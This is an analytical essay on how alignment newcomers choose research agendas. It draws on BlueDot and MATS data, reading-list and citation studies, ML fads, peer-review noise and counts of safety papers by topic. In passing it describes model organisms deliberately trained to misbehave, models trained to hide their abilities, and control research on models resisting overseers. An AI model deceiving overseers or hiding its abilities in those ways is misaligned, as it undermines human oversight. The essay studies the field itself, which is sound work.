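Many newcomers discover alignment research through a syllabus, a review of current work or a list of fellowship projects. The people who compile these can send hundreds of newcomers towards a topic, including many who have never looked at its karma or citations.

### From a first course to a fellowship

BlueDot Impact runs free online courses, which it calls the main entry point into the field. Its *Technical AI Safety* course takes 30 hours, spread over six days or six weeks. Participants do the reading alone, then discuss it with about eight others and an expert. The topics include training models with human feedback, interpretability, control, scalable oversight, and evaluations, which test what a model can do and how it behaves.

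BlueDot has trained more than 10,000 people across its courses since 2022. Its founder, Dewi Erwan, estimated in October 2026 that two to three thousand people work full time on making AI go well. By his estimate, BlueDot has taught at least three times as many people as the field employs, though BlueDot counts only hundreds of them as working in the field now.

Later programmes often recruit from earlier ones. ML4Good, which runs bootcamps for about 20 people at a time, looks for applicants who have taken a first step such as a BlueDot course. BlueDot introduces promising participants to the people who run fellowships, and its alumni have gone on to at least eight of these programmes, including MATS.

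In *Completing the BlueDot Technical AI Safety Course*, a software engineer credits the unit on interpretability with changing what they work on. This is one person's account, and nobody seems to have published a comparison of what participants wanted to work on before and after the course.

Companies and funders also influence what newcomers read. Arb Research wrote its review partly to help new researchers see their options, and the review links to Anthropic's list of recommended research directions. The grantmaker Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, paid for the review and was among the 2024 donors to MATS.

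### Who chooses a fellow's topic

MATS had 31 fellows and 7 mentors in its Summer 2022 cohort, and planned for 120 fellows and 100 mentors in Summer 2026. Fellows work on a project for 10 to 12 weeks in a "stream", a group with its own agenda and one or more mentors.

The mentors usually have projects in mind. One stream, on benchmarks for defensive cybersecurity, assigns the direction and lets fellows decide how to pursue it. In another, dozens of researchers from Anthropic, OpenAI and elsewhere pitch projects, though fellows can also pitch their own ideas. Fellows then get about a week to try some projects out before stating their preferences. In an agent foundations stream, the mentor and fellow choose a topic together by the second week.

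MATS received 2,203 applications for that summer and made 126 offers, according to MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* Only 19 offers went to people who hadn't ticked the empirical track, which covers experiments on AI models. MATS's *Per-stream-cluster attribute profiles* breaks most of the empirical streams down by agenda:

| Agenda | Streams | People who applied | People whom at least one stream ranked |
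|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 8 | 604 | 41 |
| Dangerous capability evaluations | 11 | 699 | 60 |
| Control and oversight | 13 | 627 | 59 |
| Security | 2 | 142 | 4 |
| Other | 1 | 178 | 4 |

Offers went to people near the top of the streams' rankings, so the last column shows only roughly where the places went. People could apply to several agendas, and one stream counts under both interpretability and control. The table also leaves out Neel Nanda's interpretability stream, which selects its fellows separately, so it understates interpretability.

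Applicants were spread fairly evenly across the three main agendas, but mentors were not. Interpretability had eight streams, compared with 13 for control and oversight, but it drew nearly as many applicants, and a smaller share of them were ranked. Applicants were sorted partly by skill. Strong mathematics was the best predictor of being ranked in interpretability, while software engineering and soft skills mattered most in control and oversight.

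Fellows don't always get the stream they wanted. In MATS's *Stream–applicant matching*, 40 of the 108 people who accepted a place went to their first choice and 66 to one of their top three. Those who missed their preferred streams didn't necessarily change topics, because someone's first and fourth choices may well belong to the same agenda.

Mentors largely determine the topics, so it matters who picks them. In *MATS mentor selection*, Filan and Kidd describe a "chain of trust" for winter 2024–25, in which MATS chose advisers, the advisers helped choose mentors, and the mentors chose fellows. The 87 people who applied to be mentors asked for a total of 223 fellows, while MATS expected to take 80. Twelve advisers from non-profits, company safety teams, think tanks and grantmakers rated the applicants, with about four advisers reviewing a typical application. If the advisers had all favoured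 the same agenda, newcomers would have seen only the mentors who were selected, and not those the advisers had marked down.

MATS has used this power to reduce crowding. After its winter 2023–24 programme, it decided to move away from "such a large interpretability dominance" and to set up an advisory board for choosing mentors. A year later, interpretability researchers made up a smaller share of accepted mentors than of mentor applicants. So an agenda's share of fellows can fall because of the organisers' decisions, even if newcomers are as interested in it as before.

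### What the lists have in common

Governments and companies can also consult an official list. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann et al., 2026) sets out priorities that more than 100 contributors from 13 countries discussed. The table compares the topics in the paper's summary with those that BlueDot and MATS name when describing what they offer.

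| Topic | BlueDot's course | MATS | Singapore Consensus summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluations and red-teaming (attacking a system to find its flaws) | yes | yes | yes |
| Control | yes | yes | yes |
| Scalable oversight | yes | yes | in part |
| Interpretability | yes | yes | no |
| Agent foundations | no | yes | no |
| Biosecurity | no | yes | yes |
| Unlearning (removing dangerous knowledge from a model) | no | no | yes |

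Evaluations and control appear in all three, but the agreement on control is loose. The Singapore Consensus uses the word for any monitoring of a finished system and intervention when something goes wrong, not only for work on models that may resist their overseers. Its summary also includes a call for ways to verify AI systems that supervise other AI systems, which is one part of the problem scalable oversight tries to solve.

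The Singapore summary probably leaves out interpretability because of how it is organised, not because the contributors rejected it. The summary is for policymakers and is arranged by danger, such as cyberattacks or loss of control, while interpretability is a method that could help with several of them. Agent foundations is easier for a newcomer to miss altogether, since someone could take BlueDot's course and read the Singapore summary without coming across the term.

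Arb Research's longer inventory includes some topics that are missing from all three. One is inoculation prompting, in which developers ask a model to misbehave mildly during training so that it doesn't learn to misbehave more generally. Another is steering, which changes a model's internal signals while it runs. Both are narrow techniques that a course or mentor could cover under a broader heading, so I wouldn't call them neglected on this evidence.

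### Does a place on a list matter?

People who compile reading lists may choose papers that newcomers would have chosen anyway. Cases where a paper's place on a list had little to do with its merit can help show whether lists influence what newcomers choose.

arXiv announces new papers in a daily list, in the order they arrived. Authors can time a submission to get the top place, and those who do may have better papers, so Haque and Ginsparg looked separately at papers that seemed to have come first by accident. Over the following years, astrophysics papers in first place had a median citation count 83% higher than papers lower down, and the accidental ones still had an advantage of 44%.

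A follow-up, *Last but not Least* (2010), found that papers near the end of the daily list also gained readers and citations. One likely reason is that arXiv's separate page for the past five days shows each day's papers in reverse order. About 85% of the computer scientists who read the listings on the web used that page, so the bottom of the daily list may have been the better position for a machine learning paper.

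The evidence from economics is cleaner because the US National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) sends out its weekly list of new working papers in an effectively random order. According to *It's Good to Be First*, the paper at the top was about 30% more likely to be viewed, downloaded and later cited. The suggested explanation is that busy readers look at only the first few papers.

Alignment reading lists are long enough to encourage skimming. Arb Research admits that its review is "still too long to read". The review starts with the large AI companies and then covers iterative alignment, so readers who stop early will have seen a lot of company research and little theory.

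These studies concern the position of papers already on a list. Thompson and Hanley (2017), in *Science Is Shaped by Wikipedia*, tested whether inclusion itself matters. They paid PhD students to write 43 short articles on graduate-level chemistry topics missing from Wikipedia, then uploaded a random half and held back the rest. The uploaded articles averaged more than 4,400 views a month.

The researchers compared the wording of all 43 articles with that of chemistry papers from the six months before the upload and from a six-month period starting three months after it. They scored each pair's similarity from 0 to 100%, giving rare words more weight. Similarity to the articles they held back fell by 0.026 percentage points as chemists moved on to other subjects. Similarity to the uploaded articles rose slightly, so the changes in the two groups differed by 0.033 percentage points.

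That is small compared with the average similarity of about 1.5%, but most chemistry papers are unrelated to any given article. The number of papers closely similar to an uploaded article rose by about 7%. Thompson and Hanley estimate that each article influenced about 250 papers to some extent.

The effect was strongest in the papers' introductions and, among the main sections, weakest in their methods. Wikipedia may have changed how chemists described their work more than what they did in the laboratory. But many of those papers must have reported experiments that began before the upload, so the trial could easily have missed a change in methods.

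Papers cited in the uploaded articles also seemed to benefit. By one statistical method, they received 91% more citations than papers cited in the withheld articles. By another, which gives less weight to a few heavily cited papers, the difference was smaller and could have been due to chance.

A second round of the trial, on econometrics, was too small to show much. Its articles got less than a thirtieth as many views as the chemistry articles. An obscure reading list won't influence many people, whatever is on it. A course is different because its participants have set aside time to read what it assigns.

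Older evidence about selection by journalists comes from a 1978 newspaper strike, when *New York Times* reporters kept writing up medical papers but the stories never reached readers. Researchers could therefore separate the effect of publicity from the reporters' skill at spotting important work. Thompson and Hanley recount that coverage in the newspaper raised a paper's citations by about 73% in the first year.

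So lists do steer attention, at least towards individual papers, but none of these studies tracked career choices. A newcomer who reads about control because a course assigns it still has to decide whether to spend years on it, and by then they will have talked to mentors and looked at the available jobs.

### When compilers copy earlier lists

Few people start a reading list from nothing. Suppose 60 equally good papers compete for ten places, and the first compiler picks ten at random. Each year a new compiler keeps nine, drops one at random and adds one of the 50 that were left out. After *t* years, the chance that one of the original ten is on the list is

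1/6 + (5/6) × 0.88^t.

For a paper that the first compiler left out, the chance is

1/6 − (1/6) × 0.88^t.

After five years these chances are 61% and 8%. After ten they are still 40% and 12%, although the papers are equally good. If each compiler replaced five papers instead of one, the original ten would lose nearly all their advantage within five years.

Copying also makes agreement between lists look more impressive than it is. If four courses adapt the same syllabus, a newcomer may think four experts chose a paper when only one did, which is the double counting TsviBT warned about.

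The Singapore Consensus openly updates its 2025 edition and draws on the International AI Safety Report, a review backed by 29 governments, and on other recent attempts to set priorities. Yoshua Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report and sits on the steering committee for the consensus. When a topic appears in both documents, the two recommendations are therefore not fully independent.

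The writers did more than copy, though. Participants commented over several rounds, and societal resilience (preparation for failures and misuse that prevention doesn't stop) got its own section in the 2026 edition. Casper and Mindermann attribute this to a year of growing incidents, which is a change in evidence rather than fashion. A process aimed at broad agreement may still pass over a topic with a handful of strong advocates, even if they turn out to be right.

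A compiler can also bring such a topic to newcomers, because one person is enough to put it on a list. A post that only six people understand won't get much karma, but if one of the six runs a course, every participant may read it. MATS did something similar when choosing mentors. It normally accepted those who averaged at least 7 out of 10, but it also took some who scored between 5 and 7 to make the research more varied. Filan and Kidd write that, for certain neglected areas, it paid special attention to advisers who specialised in them.

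This works only if the compiler knows that the neglected work exists. Arb Research went through every alignment paper on arXiv and every Alignment Forum post, yet its review still leans towards legible work. A good idea that its author hasn't yet explained well is probably hard to recognise in a quick look.

### Common knowledge and a common choice

A field needs some shared reading. If every newcomer learns the aims of interpretability, control and agent foundations, more people can follow a post outside their own speciality and notice when it is wrong. They should then rely less on karma and famous names. Spreading newcomers across more topics isn't a good enough reason to give each of them a different syllabus.

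A syllabus can steer newcomers toward the same topics when they treat it as a list of the problems worth working on. BlueDot presents its course as a map that helps people find where their skills would be most useful. Such a course can lead people to many different topics, but it covers only part of the field, and newcomers can't easily choose an agenda they haven't heard of.

The MATS applications suggest that newcomers favor the same few agendas. Interpretability, evaluations, and control and oversight each attracted between 600 and 700 people, and BlueDot's course teaches all of them. The course may lead people to these subjects, or it may cover them because they offer fellowships and jobs.

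Interest in theory seems to exceed the supply of places. For summer 2026, 687 applicants, nearly a third of the total, ticked the theory track, though ticking a box takes little effort. For winter 2027, MATS's *Find your fit in AI safety research* lists 34 streams under the empirical track and six under theory, and four of those six also appear under empirical.

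## Does machine learning research follow fads?

Alignment researchers borrow many of their methods from machine learning and publish at some of the same conferences, so they may pick up its fashions too. Machine learning is much larger and better documented, which makes it easier to measure how much researchers crowd into the same topics. It is harder to tell whether the crowding is a fad, because paper counts can show interest rising and falling but not whether new evidence justified the change.

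### Attention since 2017

Lu, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion*, analysed 7.2 million English-language computer science papers from 1990 to 2025, using keywords as a stand-in for attention. They took the ten most distinctive words from each abstract, those prominent there but rare in other abstracts from the same year. They then counted how many papers each word was distinctive in and calculated the Gini coefficient of those counts.

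The coefficient stayed near 0.26 until 2017, the year researchers introduced the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. It then rose to 0.33 within eight years. Citations also became more unequal. Their Gini coefficient rose from 0.60 to a peak of 0.69, then fell slightly. Meanwhile, AI grew from 40% of computer science papers to over 55%.

Keywords measure topics only indirectly. If researchers who had five names for a technique settled on one, the coefficient would rise although nobody had changed topic. The measure can also miss crowding, since a word that appears in nearly every abstract no longer stands out in any of them. Lu and colleagues found the same rise with five or fifteen keywords per abstract, but that check doesn't address either problem.

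The coefficient also barely moved after 2012, when the image-recognition network AlexNet started the boom in deep learning (the training of neural networks with many layers). So a breakthrough doesn't always narrow researchers' attention, at least by this measure. The transformer may have had a bigger effect because it worked for text, images and much else.

Lu and colleagues labelled 3.7 million authors as working in AI, systems or theory, based on where most of their papers fell each year. The labels changed 918,862 times, and 53.8% of the changes were moves into AI. Even if every other change was a move out of AI, moves in outnumbered moves out by about 70,000. Not all of these were career changes, though. Someone who publishes one paper a year gets a new label whenever that paper falls in another category, and the AI category includes topics as varied as image denoising and fuzzy logic.

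In Lu and colleagues' analysis, researchers are most likely to move into AI almost 32 years after their first publication and at the 82nd percentile of past output, though the paper describes the typical person who moves as mid-career and moderately established. When researchers are ranked by citations instead, the coefficients put the peak beyond the 100th percentile, so the chance of moving keeps rising with status. The people most likely to switch therefore aren't impressionable newcomers, though many newcomers may have started in AI and had no need to switch.

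### Births and deaths of ideas

Lu and colleagues also treated each noun in a title or abstract as an idea. A noun is established in a given year if at least ten papers use it that year and at least ten use it the next. It is born the first year it is established and dies after three years without being established, though it can come back later.

The share of newborn nouns jumped after AlexNet and again after the transformer, and declined after each jump. The number of living nouns grew along an S-shaped curve towards a ceiling, and each breakthrough raised that ceiling. Towards the end of each cycle, the number fell below the curve. The drop was slight in the AlexNet cycle and steep in the transformer cycle. Lu and colleagues conclude that bigger breakthroughs exhaust their ideas faster and leave less variety for the next one to draw on. They found a similar pattern in structural biology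 after two advances in determining protein shapes.

Nouns are a crude measure of ideas. "Transformer" and "attention" were in use long before 2017, so a count of new nouns probably misses the main idea of the period. A fall in new nouns could also mean that researchers were developing a good idea, which may not require new words. The most recent figures are especially unreliable because a noun needs another year of data before it counts. Lu and colleagues accept that the period since large language models took off is too short for a definite claim.

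Their data do show a field that has converged, but copying, shared evidence, easier work and money could each have produced the same curves.

### Sudden surges of topics

*Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026) tracks topics across 80,814 papers that five leading conferences accepted from 2017 to 2025. Fewer than 340 papers a year had a language-model keyword up to 2022, but 3,720 did in 2025, nearly a fifth of that year's papers. Papers on diffusion models, which generate images and other data by removing noise step by step, rose from about 128 in 2022 to 2,101 in 2025. Papers on reinforcement learning, which trains systems by reward, increased only about as fast as the total number of accepted papers.

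They then tested whether anyone could have seen the surges coming. They say a topic surged if its best year in 2023–2025 had at least three times as many papers as 2022. Their warning signal requires four things:

- The topic first reached three papers a year within the past three years.
- It grew at least 2.5-fold in one of the last two years.
- It appeared at three or more of the five conferences.
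- It had between 5 and 300 papers in the latest year.

They set these thresholds using data up to 2021, then applied them to the 223 topics that had at least ten papers in 2022.

| | Surged by 2025 | Did not surge |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged in 2022 | 19 | 52 |
| Not flagged | 11 | 141 |

The signal caught 19 of the 30 surges, or 63%. Only 27% of the topics it flagged surged, but that is twice the 13.5% rate among all topics. The false alarms included federated learning, which trains a model across many devices without pooling their data. The topic was growing quickly in 2022 and then levelled off.

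Khanbayov and Kurban's definition of a surge is easier to meet when the whole field is growing, although they say that their relative threshold avoids this problem. The five conferences accepted 2.3 times as many papers in 2025 as in 2022, so a topic could triple its number of papers while its share of the total rose by only about a third.

A surge isn't necessarily a fad either, and most of these topics haven't had time to decline. Neural radiance fields, a way of building 3D scenes from photographs, did decline. The topic peaked at 31 papers at the main computer vision conference in 2023, then fell as a rival technique, 3D Gaussian splatting, took off. That fall was a sign of progress if researchers switched because the new technique was better.

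Khanbayov and Kurban also advise researchers choosing a direction to pick topics that meet criteria much like those in the warning signal. These criteria would be very useful to the strategic researchers in Olszewski's model. If many followed this advice, their choices would help cause the surges that the signal predicts.

Alignment topics are part of this growth. The signal missed interpretability, which grew 4.4-fold, because it was too old to count as a new topic. For 2025 the signal flags mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer a network's algorithms, which went from 27 papers to 100 in a year. *Multi-Dimensional Knowledge Profiling with Large-Scale Literature Database and Hierarchical Retrieval* (Xue, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) grouped over 100,000 papers from 22 conferences by topic and found the steepest growth in safety and robustness. Some of this may be fashion,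 but people also have more reason to study AI safety now that AI systems can do more.

### Two committees, the same papers

Peer review is supposed to keep fads from determining what gets published. NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, has twice tested how reliable its reviewing is by sending about a tenth of its submissions to two separate committees. Cortes and Lawrence ran the first test in 2014 and revisited it in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues report the second in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023).

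| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers that both committees reviewed | 166 | 882 |
| Committees disagreed on acceptance | 26% | 23% |
| Disagreement expected from random decisions | 38% | 35% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | 49% | 51% |

About half of the accepted papers would have been different if the conference had rerun its reviewing. The people in charge of the disputed papers told Beygelzimer and colleagues in 48% of their answers that the paper could have gone either way. But the two committees agreed no more often on the best work. In 2021 they chose 29 and 25 papers for special presentations, and only three papers were chosen by both.

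Cortes and Lawrence split the 2014 scores into a part that reviewers shared and a part particular to each reviewer. After they corrected for harsh and generous reviewers, the two parts were about equal. They found no significant correlation between accepted papers' scores and their citations seven years later, but they did find one for rejected papers, so reviewers seem better at spotting weak papers than at ranking good ones. The accepted papers all had fairly high scores, though, so their correlation may be misleadingly low, as with karma in LessWrong's yearly review.

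Noise in peer review doesn't by itself favour fashionable topics. It can even help unfashionable ones, since another committee may accept a paper that the first disliked. Cortes and Lawrence defend some inconsistency for this reason, because it can prevent a type of paper from being rejected everywhere.

Fads affect which papers get accepted when reviewers favor the same topics. Suppose three reviewers each give a paper an extra half point on the ten-point scale because its topic is fashionable. The 2014 estimates imply that the average of three reviewers' scores has a standard deviation of about 1.3 points. If scores follow a bell curve, the extra half point would raise a typical submission's chance of acceptance from 23% to about 36%. Few people would notice, because committees that disagree on half of the accepted papers can defend almost any individual decision.

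The NeurIPS tests couldn't have detected this bias, because both committees came from the same community. Both would have given the extra half point, and it would have looked like agreement. The shared half of the scores may therefore reflect fashion as well as merit.

Nobody seems to have repeated the two-committee test since 2021. NeurIPS ran a different experiment in 2026, randomly assigning reviewers to work with or without help from a language model. Huang (2026), in *The Review Lottery*, used public scores to estimate how often two committees would disagree at ICLR, another large machine learning conference. Simulated pairs of committees disagreed on 20 to 25% of papers, with no robust trend from 2017 to 2025. When Huang compared the method with the 2021 test, it gave 21.9%, while the real committees had disagreed on 26.6% of the papers that weren't withdrawn, so the true figure for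 ICLR may be higher.

Lu and colleagues report that reviewers' stated confidence fell from 3.9 to 2.9 on a five-point scale between 2017 and 2025. But their data from before 2021 cover only ICLR, so part of the fall could come from the change in which conferences were included.

### When prolific authors do more of the reviewing

Conferences need more reviewers as submissions grow, and several now expect people who submit papers to review as well. Lu and colleagues simulated what might happen if the people who submitted most also reviewed most.

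Their simulation has 100 scientists and represents topics as points on a plane. Five prolific scientists submit an average of 20 papers per round, and the other 95 submit two each. Three reviewers score each paper, and the top quarter are accepted. A paper scores lower if it is far from its author's speciality, which represents lower quality, or from the reviewer's own taste. Scientists then move towards the topics they have written about, and accepted papers have ten times as much influence on this movement as rejected ones.

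A scientist's chance of being picked to review a paper depends on how well their taste matches it, and is proportional to 1 + *ρk*, where *k* is the number of papers they submitted that round and *ρ* is the strength of the rule. Ignoring taste, the five prolific scientists do 5% of the reviewing when *ρ* is 0 and about a third when *ρ* is 15. Over 120 rounds, the accepted papers cluster more tightly around these scientists' tastes than they do without the rule, even though their share of the reviewing seems fair, since they also write about a third of the papers.

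The simulation's settings make this result likely. The five prolific scientists start with nearly identical interests, and a mismatch with the reviewer's taste counts against a paper 7.5 times as much as an equal distance from the author's speciality. If prolific authors had varied interests, assigning them more reviews probably wouldn't push the field towards any one topic. Lu and colleagues say the simulation shows that narrowing can happen, and that they set the numbers by hand.

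Actual reviewing rules are also looser. In 2026, ICML, another large conference, required authors to nominate a qualified reviewer for each paper, and required anyone with four or more papers to review or help run the conference. The four-paper rule doesn't make someone with twenty papers review five times as much as someone with four.

### Why the classics stay on top

Noisy reviewing may also increase the number of papers submitted. In the 2021 test, a paper rejected by one committee had a 15% chance of being accepted by the other, so resubmitting a rejected paper unchanged can be worthwhile. Su and Su, two of ICML's organisers, warn in *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for self-ranking in reviews* that noisy scores encourage authors to submit more borderline work and hope for luck.

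New ideas may find it harder to get noticed when a field publishes many papers. In *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, Chu and Evans (2021) examined 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers in 241 subjects. They compared each subject's 50 most-cited papers in one year with the next year's list. The correlation between the two rankings was about 0.25 in a subject with 1,000 new papers a year and 0.74 in one with 100,000, so the top papers in the larger subject stayed much the same and in a similar order.

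The most-cited papers also received a larger share of citations as electrical engineering grew. The top 1% received 8.6% when the field published about 10,000 papers a year and 16.7% when it published 100,000. The bottom half's share fell from 43.7% to little more than 20%.

Chu and Evans offer two explanations. Overloaded readers and reviewers may make sense of new work by relating it to papers they already know, which pushes authors to cite those papers. New ideas may also arrive so fast that they displace one another before any can spread. The pattern goes beyond preferential attachment, in which a new paper can still climb the citation rankings gradually. In the largest fields, the few newcomers that reached the top 0.1% typically got there within a year, compared with about nine years in a field that published 1,000 papers a year.

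Large fields also tend to be older, and an old field may have already found its best foundations. In their *Supplementary Information for Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science*, Chu and Evans say they can't directly rule this out. Once they allow for the calendar year, a tenfold increase in papers raises the correlation between yearly rankings by 0.09, compared with about 0.25 in the raw figures, so size seems to matter much less after the adjustment. But size does seem to change how individual authors cite. When a field grew tenfold, the same author's citations became about two percentage points more likely to go to the top 0.1% of papers.

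A field can have both fads and a fixed list of classics, even though the two are almost opposites. Topics can surge and then settle around a few early papers that everyone cites.

### When a crowd is useful

A paper describing a quick way to measure protein has been the most cited in molecular biology since 1982, yet Chu and Evans admit that nobody would call the field stagnant. Biologists who use the same method can compare results and build on them, and the citations mostly show that the method works.

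Crowding has similar benefits in machine learning. When thousands of people use the same network design, they share code, find its faults quickly and can rerun one another's experiments. A blog post about Chu and Evans's paper, *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science (PNAS)* (2021), calls their argument plausible but makes an exception for tools that a small laboratory can check for itself, such as deep learning.

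Whether researchers should concentrate on one approach also depends on the size of the field. Suppose approach A has a 60% chance of being the right one and approach B has a 10% chance. Each researcher on the right approach has a 5% chance of making the breakthrough, independently of the others. The table shows the chance that at least one researcher makes the breakthrough.

| Researchers in the field | Everyone works on A | One in ten works on B |
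|---|---|---|
| 10 | 24.1% | 22.7% |
| 100 | 59.6% | 63.4% |

The small field does better if everyone works on A. In the large field, the last ten people on A add almost nothing and would be more useful on B. Shared tools strengthen the case for A if each extra person makes the others more productive.

Deep learning is evidence both for and against following popular research directions. A minority of researchers kept working on it for decades after most of the field had given up, and if they had followed the consensus, nobody would have built AlexNet. Once it worked, researchers rushed into it and produced far better translation, image recognition and language models than the field probably would have if it had spread its effort evenly.

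Lu and colleagues accept that concentration can be efficient while researchers are developing a successful approach, but they worry that it depletes the variety of ideas from which the next approach has to come. Deep learning's history suggests that a small minority of researchers can be enough to sustain an idea, so preserving variety doesn't require spreading research evenly across approaches. However, people chose deep learning as an example because it succeeded, and many other minority programmes stayed small because they didn't work.

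AlexNet won people over with a result that sceptics could check on a public image-recognition test. An unpopular alignment agenda with no such test yet could be right and still fail to attract the people it needs.

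## Which alignment agendas get the attention?

Interpretability has more papers than any other alignment topic, both at the big machine learning conferences and in the field's own yearly review. Some other agendas employ dozens of people but hardly appear at conferences, where most safety papers come from researchers with no known tie to the field's own organisations.

### Safety papers at three conferences

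A small team with a BlueDot grant had a language model read the title and abstract of every main-conference paper that ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS accepted from 2019 to 2026, except NeurIPS 2026, which had not yet taken place. The model classified 2,328 of the 55,794 papers (4.2%) as AI safety. Their share rose from 0.3% in 2019 (nine papers) to 8.3% in 2026 (999 papers). The model then assigned each safety paper one topic.

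| Topic | Papers | Share of safety papers |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 657 | 28.2% |
| Alignment training | 457 | 19.6% |
| Adversarial robustness (withstanding inputs designed to cause failure) | 298 | 12.8% |
| Red-teaming | 286 | 12.3% |
| Safeguards (filters and other defences around a finished model) | 199 | 8.5% |
| Scalable oversight | 164 | 7.0% |
| Dangerous capability evaluations | 55 | 2.4% |
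| Monitoring | 53 | 2.3% |
| Multi-agent safety | 45 | 1.9% |
| Scheming and deception | 34 | 1.5% |
| Agent foundations | 27 | 1.2% |
| Policy and governance | 26 | 1.1% |
| Control | 9 | 0.4% |
| Strategy and forecasting | 8 | 0.3% |
| Model organisms (models trained to misbehave so that people can study them) | 5 | 0.2% |
| Biological risk | 3 | 0.1% |
| AI welfare | 2 | 0.1% |

The four largest topics have 73% of the papers, and the Gini coefficient across all 17 is 0.65. This apparently high inequality depends on how the conference team divided the papers into topics. Arb Research divides interpretability into 14 parts. If the conference team had split its 657 interpretability papers into 14 equal topics, the coefficient would have been 0.53.

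Three quarters of the safety papers date from 2025 and 2026, so the table mostly describes recent work. Adversarial robustness was the largest topic from 2020 to 2022. It didn't shrink after that, but interpretability grew faster and overtook it in 2023. The conferences accepted only 114 safety papers of any kind through 2022, so at least 184 of the 298 robustness papers came later.

The count leaves out workshop papers, preprints and blog posts, which make up much of alignment research. It also puts each paper under only one topic, so a paper that uses interpretability to catch a deceptive model is missing from either the interpretability total or the deception total.

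It is also hard to say which papers count as "safety". The model had to separate safety papers from three other classes: general capabilities, ethics and fairness, and a class for truthfulness, reliability and explainability. That last class is close to interpretability. Because safety papers are rare, wrongly labelling just 1% of the other papers as safety would have added about 530 papers, nearly a quarter of the safety total.

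The error rate must have been lower than that in 2019, when the model picked only nine of 2,701 papers. It may have risen since, because so many ordinary papers are now about the behaviour of language models. Even so, such errors couldn't easily produce a 25-fold rise in the share of safety papers.

### The field's own list

A second source, Arb Research's review, covers the year to 30 November 2025 and draws on forum posts as well as papers. According to the *Methodology* page on the review's website, the compilers also went through every LessWrong post tagged "AI" and the papers of about 120 safety researchers. Their arXiv search covered papers with "AI alignment", "AI safety" or "steerability" in the title or abstract.

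The review has 772 listings outside its sections on individual companies, counting a paper once for each agenda it appears under. Of these, 202 are in the section *White-box safety (i.e. Interpretability)*. The table compares shares of the two totals, using the closest match for each topic. The staff estimates are from Arb Research.

| Topic | Share of conference safety papers | Share of Arb Research's listings | Estimated full-time staff |
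|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 28.2% | 26.2% | 384 to 934 |
| Red-teaming | 12.3% | 7.4% | over 100 |
| Safeguards | 8.5% | 0.8% | over 100 |
| Capability evaluations | 2.4% | 4.4% | over 100 |
| Agent foundations | 1.2% | 1.3% | not given |
| Model organisms, or emergent misalignment | 0.2% | 2.2% | 10 to 50 |

The interpretability range comes from adding up the estimates for all 14 parts, so anyone who works on two of them counts twice.

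The two sources give very similar figures for interpretability, though one covers eight years of conferences and the other covers a single year of work from all venues. Interpretability's lead is therefore probably real and not a result of conference reviewers' preferences. The small differences for other agendas mean little because the two sources' categories don't match exactly. The tenfold gaps for safeguards and model organisms are harder to dismiss, but they go in opposite directions, so conferences lagging behind the forums wouldn't explain both.

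Agent foundations looks equally small in both, which is surprising for a subject discussed mostly on forums. It looks small because Arb Research uses the name narrowly and has separate headings for related theory, such as how to build an AI that accepts correction, or whether different minds arrive at the same concepts. Together with agent foundations, these have 65 listings, or 8.4%. The conference team had only one theoretical topic and may have put some of this work under other headings.

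Ranking agendas by publications can also give the opposite order from ranking them by staff. Arb Research's eight theory headings other than agent foundations have 55 listings and an estimated 14 to 73 people, while Safeguards has six listings and more than 100 people. Staff numbers matter more for judging whether too many people work on the same thing.

The staff estimates are the weakest numbers. Many are ranges whose upper end is five or ten times the lower end. The review relies on public information, and its compilers say they specialize in almost none of the work it covers. They warn that omitting a paper or researcher isn't strong evidence against their relevance.

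The listings had mistakes too. A commenter from AE Studio, a company with its own alignment team, pointed out that the review had linked to three of the company's papers under false titles, apparently invented by a language model. The review now has the real titles. An error like that wouldn't change the counts much, but it shows how little attention even careful compilers can give each of 70 agendas.

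Arb Research acknowledges that it mostly captures legible work. This limitation matters more because it affects both sources in the same direction. Neither will include a half-formed idea explained only in conversation, so we can't infer from their agreement about interpretability how much effort goes into work that nobody has written up yet.

### Model organisms on forums and at conferences

In alignment research, a model organism is an AI system that researchers have deliberately trained to misbehave so they can study how the misbehaviour arises and test whether a monitor or a new training method deals with it. The name comes from biology, where researchers use fruit flies and mice in a similar way.

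Only five conference papers in eight years are on this topic. Arb Research's review has no heading for it, but lists 17 outputs in the year under the nearest one, emergent misalignment, including a paper called *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*. Emergent misalignment is the finding that training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour can make it behave badly in general. Arb Research calls it a new agenda that "quickly led to a stream of exciting work", and puts its funding from Coefficient Giving at more than $1 million.

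Other model organisms appear in different parts of the review. Under lie detection, for example, it covers work on spotting models that researchers have trained to hide their abilities. Forum readers would therefore come across the method often, while readers of conference proceedings might never learn its name.

Part of this gap comes from how papers are labeled. If researchers build a deceptive model to test an interpretability tool, their paper may fall under either interpretability or deception in the conference count. Timing also matters, because emergent misalignment was new in 2025 and a conference paper can take most of a year to go from first draft to proceedings. The size of the gap is unknown, since nobody seems to have counted forum posts by topic in a comparable way.

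Still, someone who planned a career using conference proceedings alone would get a poor idea of what alignment teams do day to day, and someone who read only the forums might not realise how many people at universities work on adversarial robustness.

### Who publishes and who pays

The conference team also searched the full text of the safety papers for names on a list of safety organisations, training programmes and funders. It then used a language model to check whether each name was an author's employer, a source of support or a passing mention.

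About 600 of the roughly 2,300 papers had a confirmed tie to someone on the list. The share was five of nine papers in 2019 and about a third across all years except 2026. In 2026 it was 16%, or 150 of the 954 papers whose text the team could get. So the field's own organisations publish more each year, but the number of safety papers from others is growing much faster.

Arb Research thinks the field is growing by around 20% a year, yet the number of safety papers at the three conferences doubled between 2024 and 2025, from 370 to 744. Both figures could be right if most of the new authors are machine learning researchers who have taken up a safety topic without joining an alignment organisation.

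The true share of papers with a tie is somewhat higher than 16%. The team checked only the first page and the start of the acknowledgements, and estimates that it missed about 10% of affiliations. If it missed a tenth of the ties in 2026, the total would be about 167 papers, or 17 to 18%, which is still far below the earlier share.

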